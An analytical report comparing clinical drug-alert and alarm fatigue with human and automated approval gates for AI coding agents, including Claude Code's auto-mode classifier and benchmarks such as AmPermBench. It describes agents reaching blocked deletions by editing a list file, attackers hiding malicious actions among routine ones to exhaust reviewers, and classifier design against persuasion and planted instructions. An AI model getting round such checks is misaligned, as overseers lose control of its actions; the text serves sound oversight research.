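When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against a database of rules and the patient's record. If it finds a possible problem, such as too high a dose, an allergy or an interaction with another drug the patient takes, it interrupts the doctor with a message. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an interaction alert explains the possible harm and often recommends extra monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes one such system in which the doctor can proceed, revise the order, stop it or order more laboratory tests.

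A bedside monitor continuously measures a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure. It sounds an alarm when a reading stays outside set limits for a few seconds, or when an algorithm detects an abnormal heart rhythm. The nurse has to leave other work to check on the patient, and may silence the alarm without checking. The nurse hasn't proposed anything, so there is no action to approve or stop.

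Overriding a prescribing alert corresponds to approving a coding agent's command, since both let the action go ahead. But the doctor chose the drug for a reason, so an override can mean sticking to a considered decision, whereas the agent proposed the command, and its user may never have thought about it before the request appeared. Good judgment is therefore a more plausible explanation for a high override rate than for a high approval rate.

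A clinical alert, however, gives the doctor a specific reason to stop, which an ordinary approval request does not. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts is discounting evidence of danger, while a user who approves 97% of requests has usually seen no such evidence. The closest equivalent in agent systems is an alert that asks a person to review an action that software has flagged as suspicious.

### Override rates over two decades

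Van der Sijs began studying drug safety alerts after doctors at a Dutch hospital admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them. The resulting thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Serious overdose alerts were an exception, and clinicians in one hospital overrode 27% of them.

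Newer reviews give similar figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Rates vary so much that neither average is a good prediction for any particular hospital.

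Override rates can also rise over time. In one hospital in van der Sijs's review, the rate for allergy alerts went from about 50% to 75% in five years. Habituation could explain this, but so could doctors learning that the alerts were usually wrong.

### Whether the overrides were mistakes

Van der Sijs points out that overriding an alert is often the right decision. The patient may have taken the drug safely before, there may be no good alternative, or the allergy in the record may be an error. Cancelling an order because of a mistaken alert can deprive a patient of treatment.

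Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts that clinicians received while treating outpatients between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode about half of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. The first two columns below come from Poly and colleagues' summary, and the last is derived from them.

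| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Preferred-drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but their overrides of interaction alerts were far more likely to be wrong. A hospital that judged its doctors by override rates alone would focus on allergy alerts instead of interaction alerts.

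The figures also set an upper limit on the catch rate, meaning the share of alerts deserving action that clinicians acted on. Clinicians accepted 39.8% of interaction alerts and inappropriately overrode another 53%. Even if every acceptance was correct, they acted on 43% of the interaction alerts that deserved action. For allergy alerts, the upper limit is 78%.

An older study of alerts about drug doses for patients with kidney problems, included in van der Sijs's review, also allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Clinicians overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the correct ones, and more than a third of the alerts were false. These figures are consistent only if clinicians overrode nearly all of the false alerts. They therefore followed 52% of the correct alerts (the catch rate) and almost none of the false ones (the false-alarm rate). If the false-alarm rate was 1%, d′ would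 be about 2.4 and c about 1.1. These clinicians could tell correct alerts from false ones much better than the reviewer in the worked example, whose d′ was 0.78, but they still overrode about half of the correct ones.

However, expert judgments of appropriateness vary widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues. It sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and still classed 68% as appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for an appropriate override.

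Many alerts seem unhelpful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant. Labelling alerts as severe doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts, and the pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused nearly half of the alerts.

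Patients were harmed after only a small share of overrides. In three studies from van der Sijs's review, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Of the two studies that also assessed whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm in 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

### Bedside alarms and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness among staff who hear too many alarms, many of them false or irrelevant. It drew wide attention in the United States after a hospital patient died in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but none of the staff on duty recalled hearing them.

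In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals.

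| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivering instead of pumping) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
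| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

(These are shares of alarms, not false-alarm rates, which would be much lower.)

One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked, because the patient's heart signal was faint in most of the recorded channels. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were false too.

Many true alarms also required no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 reached 30 seconds, when guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening and came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who learned from experience to ignore this alarm would usually have been right, but could have missed one of the 12.

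Some of the alarms were avoidable. One patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate just above the alarm limit. The nurse could have raised the limit and switched the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent message. The equivalent for a coding agent is a standing rule that allows one harmless command.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of monitoring on ordinary wards, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. In some hospitals, staff went further than overriding alarms and deliberately disabled them, much as many Claude Code users have switched off prompts.

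The alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded gave nurses good reason to expect nothing to be wrong. The researchers recorded what the monitors did but not how nurses responded, so their results don't show how many real emergencies nurses missed.

### Workload, repetition and past experience

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The overload explanation is that clinicians doing complex work receive more uninformative alerts than they can sort through. The desensitisation explanation is essentially that clinicians get used to a particular alert.

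The data came from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Workload, measured by patients and visits per year, had no apparent effect on how many alerts clinicians accepted. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

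If the 30% drop is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to four would give clinicians a third more reminders but cut the acceptance rate by 30%, so they would accept about 7% fewer. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

Low acceptance may cause some of the repetition, as well as result from it, because a clinician who accepts a vaccine reminder and gives the vaccine may not see that reminder again, while one who dismisses it probably will. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall further.

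Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance dropped after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine. This finding seems to conflict with Vance and colleagues' three-week app experiment, in which students caught fewer forbidden apps as the warnings continued. But the clinicians typically saw more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same format, so they may have been habituated to any new one before it first appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts for recruiting patients into a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

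The finding on workload is limited too, because yearly totals can't show whether a clinician was rushed or interrupted when a particular alert appeared. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing reminders that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared when a clinician opened a chart.

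A patient's past use of a drug has a stronger effect than any of these factors. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Its figures imply that clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously taken such painkillers, but 4% for those who had not.

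Overriding an alert for a drug the patient has tolerated before may be sensible, since the patient will often tolerate it again. Approving an agent's command because it was safe before is riskier, since a command like "make clean" can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

Hospitals have sorted alerts into severity tiers to make the serious ones stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined past records from two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that used tiers and 34% at the one that didn't.

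This was not a randomised comparison, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. A hospital would also get a rate of exactly 100% if its software did not allow clinicians to override the most severe alerts. In one system from van der Sijs's review, for example, doctors could never override a penicillin allergy alert.

More recent data show a similar gradient within a single hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often an alert stopped a prescription at each of three levels:

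| Alert level | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different problems, so the labels alone don't explain the gap. But the reminders made up 42% of all alerts and stopped very little for that many interruptions.

When van der Sijs added each alert's severity to its text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the extra overrides were of minor alerts, as with the students in the chemical plant experiment who learned to ignore yellow warnings.

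A hard-stop alert prevents the clinician from proceeding. Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard-stop alert meant to keep doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. They halted the trial because the alert delayed treatment for patients who needed it immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reports that four patients had clinically important delays.

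Blocking a harmless order can do serious damage. The earlier calculations of expected loss treated a miss as far worse than a false alarm, but for a patient who urgently needs an antibiotic, a false alarm could be just as bad. Blocking an agent's action usually does less harm, but a delay could be serious if the agent is fixing a security hole that someone is already exploiting. A hard stop with a quick way to reach a second person would reduce that harm, provided someone is available.

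### Fewer alerts and patient outcomes

Hospitals can also remove alerts that rarely help. A randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, tested software that alerted clinicians only to high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Clinicians therefore responded better to the important alerts once the others were removed, though this doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients were injured.

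*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that uses machine learning to decide when to alert. It produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. The alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. The last figure is probably per alert. If so, total changes fell by about 92%, and whether patients were safer depends on how many of the lost changes had mattered.

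At two medical centres in Boston, the same system generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing fixed-rule software would not have produced. Reviewers checked a random sample against patients' charts and found 79.7% clinically valid. That is a much higher share than one useful alert in 11, though the settings and standards differ. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that machine-learned filtering, severity tiers and requiring clinicians to justify overrides have all shown promise in single-site studies.

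Evidence that alerts make patients healthier is weaker than evidence that they change prescriptions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one prospective study, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they targeted were 14% lower, but the 95% interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but this difference is too uncertain to show whether alerts raise or lower mortality.

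*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more positive. It reviewed 69 studies, and most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. It covered more kinds of alerts, including ones based on laboratory results, so the two reviews don't directly contradict each other. It also describes an alert that was meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery and was followed by a rise in infections.

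When so few overrides lead to preventable harm, a change in prescribing can easily have no measurable health benefit. At the 0.8% rate in van der Sijs's review, doctors would have to heed about 125 more alerts to prevent one adverse event, even if heeding them never caused harm. A trial would need very many patients to detect that benefit. An agent developer trying to show that approval gates prevent damage would face the same difficulty.

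## How the share of dangerous actions changes what a reviewer catches

When harmful actions are rare, a sensible reviewer denies less often and so misses a larger share of them. Doctors who override alerts are partly following this logic, since an alert that is nearly always irrelevant is a weak reason to change an order. Signal detection theory gives the exact rule for how much to adjust, and experiments on rare targets show that people adjust in the direction it predicts. Software can also raise the share of harmful actions a reviewer sees by filtering out harmless ones first.

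### The threshold that minimises loss

A reviewer should deny an action when approving it has the larger expected loss. If p is the chance that the action is harmful, given everything the reviewer has seen, approving costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and denying costs (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong denial). Denying is therefore better when

p/(1 − p) > cost of a wrong denial/cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the action is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, these odds equal the odds before looking, b/(1 − b) for a base rate b, times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. So the reviewer should deny when

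likelihood ratio > [(1 − b)/b] × [cost of a wrong denial/cost of a miss]

Suppose approving a harmful request is 50 times as bad as denying a harmless one. If 1% of requests are harmful, a warning sign justifies a denial only if it is more than 99/50, or about 2, times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If 0.1% are harmful, it has to be more than 999/50, or about 20, times as common. A sign that is five times as common would justify a denial in the first case but not in the second.

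In the bell-curve model, the best threshold lies at d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′, measured from the centre of the harmless curve. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, like Ana and Ben, this gives:

| Base rate | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per 1,000 actions | Loss if everything is approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.34 | 74% | 9.0% | 217 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 31% | 0.6% | 41 | 50 |

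The reviewer distinguishes harmful actions from safe ones equally well in both rows, but catches less than half as large a share of the harmful ones at the lower base rate. That is the right response given the losses assigned to each kind of error. Ana, who keeps her threshold at 1, would lose about 166 at the 0.1% base rate, over three times the loss from approving everything.

Less perceptive reviewers gain little from a better threshold. At a 1% base rate, the reviewer in the worked example, with a d′ of 0.78, would do best by denying 31% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, but this lowers the loss only from 462 to 445. At 0.1%, their best threshold is so high that they would catch only about 3 of every 10,000 harmful actions. Approving everything would work about as well, unless a clearer screen or more careful reading raised their d′.

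Reviewers weigh each kind of mistake by how much it bothers them. A developer might be as bothered by a wrongly blocked command as by a leak that someone else will have to clean up. If 1% of actions are harmful, that developer needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 to deny an action. Even with a d′ of 2, the developer would catch only about 10% of harmful actions.

### Rare targets in visual search

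The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a 2007 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images. The miss rate rose considerably when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people became less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon.

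In most later experiments, making targets rarer shifted the threshold but had little or no effect on sensitivity. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared the same kind of search with targets in 1–30% of trials and with targets in 40–60%. The threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The 1.8 may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found lower sensitivity for rarer targets, but the change was very small compared with the shift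 in threshold.

In experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, the threshold rose by nearly one standard deviation more than in experiments without feedback. This is probably because, when targets are rare, the feedback nearly always confirms that the person was right to report nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count more borderline cases as targets.

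Reviewers at an approval gate seldom learn whether they were right, but they do see what happens next. When a harmless command runs without trouble, it feels like confirmation, but a command that leaks a credential often appears to run without trouble too. Reviewers may therefore get almost constant feedback that approving was correct, even when they approved a dangerous command.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied this effect in breast-cancer screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that participants missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport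 security officers.

The frequency of each kind of target matters as well as the overall rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 kinds 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If the effect carries over to agents, a reviewer used to catching careless deletions could still miss the first attempt to publish an internal report on a public website.

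Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attribute these misses to hasty responses rather than failures to see the target. People answer faster when targets are rare, and often they have already pressed the wrong key when they realize a target was there. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. An approval gate could use this by holding an approved command for a few seconds and showing a "cancel" button. This would probably do little for a reviewer who never took in the command.

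The shift may be a different size at approval gates, because reading a command differs from searching a picture. But the direction of the shift is a reason to distrust catch rates from experiments with many harmful actions. In Wauters's game, 34% of the commands were threats, and in Hossain and colleagues' comparison of screens, half of the proposed actions were harmful. Volunteers using the linked ledger caught 76% of those harmful actions, with a d′ of 1.77. They would catch 27% if they had the same d′ but were as reluctant to deny as the reviewer in the worked example.

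### Filtering before a person looks

A filter can raise the share of harmful actions among those a reviewer sees. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a filter flags 89% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then sees 89 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. That is about 129 actions instead of 10,000, and about 69% of them are harmful instead of 1%. The filter misses the other 11 harmful actions, so the reviewer never sees them.

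The two rates come from different tests of the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic published the 89% rate in August 2026, based on planted commands that its paid testers saw. It had published the 0.4% rate months earlier, based on ordinary tool calls by its own employees. No single test has produced both rates, so the example illustrates the arithmetic rather than the product's performance.

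The filter also changes when the reviewer should approve an action. If approving a harmful action is 50 times as bad as denying a harmless one, the reviewer should approve one of the 129 escalated actions only if the evidence is over 112 times as probable for a harmless action as for a harmful one. A reviewer who kept deciding as in the worked example would deny only about 12 of the 89 harmful actions, fewer than the 14 or so the same reviewer would stop without the filter. Blocking all 129 escalated actions without review would stop all 89 harmful ones.

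Asking a person is still worthwhile when the person has information the filter lacks. A user who meant the remote branches can say so with near certainty, and that answer may well be evidence with a likelihood ratio of 112 to 1.

Sending the reviewer the 9,871 actions that the filter passed would achieve very little. About 11 of them (0.11%) are harmful. Anthropic's testers denied about 5% of the planted commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, the reviewer would catch an average of about 0.5 harmful actions, and at the worked example's false-alarm rate would also deny nearly 300 harmless ones.

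You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much a weak filter can help. The model screens K records cheaply and then checks B of them carefully. If a share p of the records is worth checking and the screen conveys J bits about each one, the share of the checked records that turn out to be worth it is at most about

p + 0.59 × √(J × K/B)

Because of the square root, even a poor screen can considerably raise the share of harmful actions when there are many more records than checks. The reviewer in the worked example conveys 0.0015 bits per action and denies 311 of 10,000 actions. A screen with that much information could produce a batch that is at most 14% harmful. Only 4.4% of the actions the reviewer denies are harmful, so a real screen can fall far short of the limit. You also shows that when screening scores follow bell curves, screening more records for the same number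 of checks brings only slow, logarithmic gains.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Many actions never reach auto mode's classifier. Tools that can only read or search run without review, as do commands that match a user's narrow standing rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. Other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode suspends standing rules that would allow almost any code to run, since they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

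The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Adding the explanations and results back made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

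The instructions contain more than 20 blocking rules, including ones against mass deletion, disabling logs and scanning for credentials. They tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually results in only one retry.

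The early 2026 version had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%, but with so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier's mistake is not checking with the user, who could settle the question immediately.

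Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about what work could be lost, and when a command would upload code, it checks whether the destination is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the changes with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of attacks that included some Anthropic had never seen.

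### Harder tests of automated approval

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts vary in how exactly they name the target, how many similar items are nearby and how serious a mistake would be. A fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to touch. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were harmful.

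| Task | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which don't go through the classifier. When the usual command for deleting stored files was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that listed them instead, which had the same effect. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

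The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of harmful actions and blocking 31.9% of harmless ones. By the usual formula, that is a d′ of about −0.06, no better than guessing, whereas Anthropic's own tests imply a d′ of 3.6. When mistakes would be more serious, such as on a live system, auto mode was stricter but no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. It blocked 25% of harmful actions instead of 12%, and 35% of harmless ones instead of 9%.

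Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side. They also kept the files that controlled jobs and storage inside the project folder, which made harmful edits easier than they would be in many real projects. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also made changes since the benchmark. Even so, auto mode stopped 5 of the 22 harmful deletions in the branch task, which closely resembles the incident in Anthropic's log that auto mode is supposed to block.

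More context about the user's wishes would help with ambiguous requests, but some harm can't be seen in either the request or the command. Caper (Wu et al., October 2026) addresses this hidden harm by running a command in an isolated copy before judging it. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks with a hidden hazard, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. On the tasks where an innocent-looking command runs a destructive tool, the figures were 71.6%, 62.7% and 7.8%.

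Part of that gap could come from differences between the surrounding systems, so Wu and colleagues also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. Harm was again lower than with auto mode, at 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the tasks with destructive tools. Both approvers used the same OpenAI model, so this was a fair test of the two designs but not of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The trial run adds about half a second to each allowed command. Having a model predict a command's effects without running it also kept harm low, but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% for Caper.

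The mix that a reviewer sees depends heavily on which of these tests is the best guide. With 100 harmful actions among 10,000, the results would be:

| Source of the filter's two rates | Actions escalated | Harmful among them | Harmful actions never escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands and employees' tool calls | 129 | 89 (69%) | 11 |
| Overeager actions and employees' tool calls | 123 | 83 (68%) | 17 |
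| Caper on destructive tools and their twins | 183 | 84 (46%) | 16 |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked | 3,188 | 30 (0.9%) | 70 |

The last row is a worst case, since ordinary work contains few requests as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench. A filter that performed that badly on everything would give the reviewer 3,188 actions no more dangerous than a random sample.

### When fewer requests are safer

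Turan models what happens if the reviewer tires as requests accumulate. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

An automated guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a chosen score to the reviewer. The rest run without review. If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onward.

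Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones through unseen, while escalating too many wears out the reviewer. The safest rate lies between these extremes:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

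This curve follows from the fatigue that Turan assumes, as Turan says, and nobody measured a reviewer. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers by resting. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so the best rates in the table are weak evidence about a gate where 1% of actions are harmful.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check on the idea. Suppose a reviewer faces 100 requests, with harmful ones spread evenly, and their catch rate falls much as the testers' did, from 17% in the first 50 requests to 5% in the next 50. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches 11% of the harmful actions. If a guard escalates only the riskiest 50, and these include 90% of the harmful actions, the reviewer catches about 15% of the total. Escalating half the requests is better than reviewing them all only if that half contains at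 least 65% of the harmful actions, so choosing the half at random would make things worse. The testers' catch rate may also have fallen partly for reasons other than the number of prompts, in which case sending fewer would help less.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a stricter guard makes this easier because it sends the reviewer more routine actions. With a reviewer capacity of 25 reviews and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 filler actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 filler actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes.

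The guard needs a standard for what counts as risky. Turan measured agreement about this among three personas played by a language model, which were told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Instructions about risk tolerance therefore changed the model's labels a great deal, but how much real reviewers would disagree is still unknown.

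### Planting test items

Airport security systems can insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing reviewers in the same way, by planting dangerous commands at an approval gate. The share of planted commands a reviewer denies is the catch rate. The share of ordinary requests the reviewer denies approximates the false-alarm rate, since nearly all of those requests are harmless. Together, the two rates would show whether a reviewer who misses dangerous commands has poor sensitivity or a high threshold for denying requests. Precise estimates require many tests, though. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted commands, the estimated catch rate is 50%, give or take 14 percentage points.

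Planted items also make harmful actions seem more common, which should lower the reviewer's threshold for denying an action. In one study, airport security officers searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers did better on the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the longer blocks that followed, where targets were rarer. A practice session before a shift might therefore have much of the same effect without adding tests to live work.

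Whether lowering the threshold helps depends on where it started. In this example, two reviewers each have a d′ of 2, 1% of real requests are harmful, and a miss is 50 times as bad for the organisation as a wrong denial. Adding about 420 test commands to every 10,000 real requests would raise the harmful share to 5%. If both reviewers adjusted their thresholds to that share, the one who had treated the two errors as equally bad would catch 32% of the real harmful actions instead of 10%, and the loss per 1,000 real actions would fall from 452 to 347. The one who had weighted the errors correctly would start denying 30% of harmless actions, and the loss would rise from 217 to 334.

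Feedback about the tests can also make reviewers too ready to deny requests. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An organisation that tells reviewers about each planted command they approved should therefore track how many harmless requests they deny.

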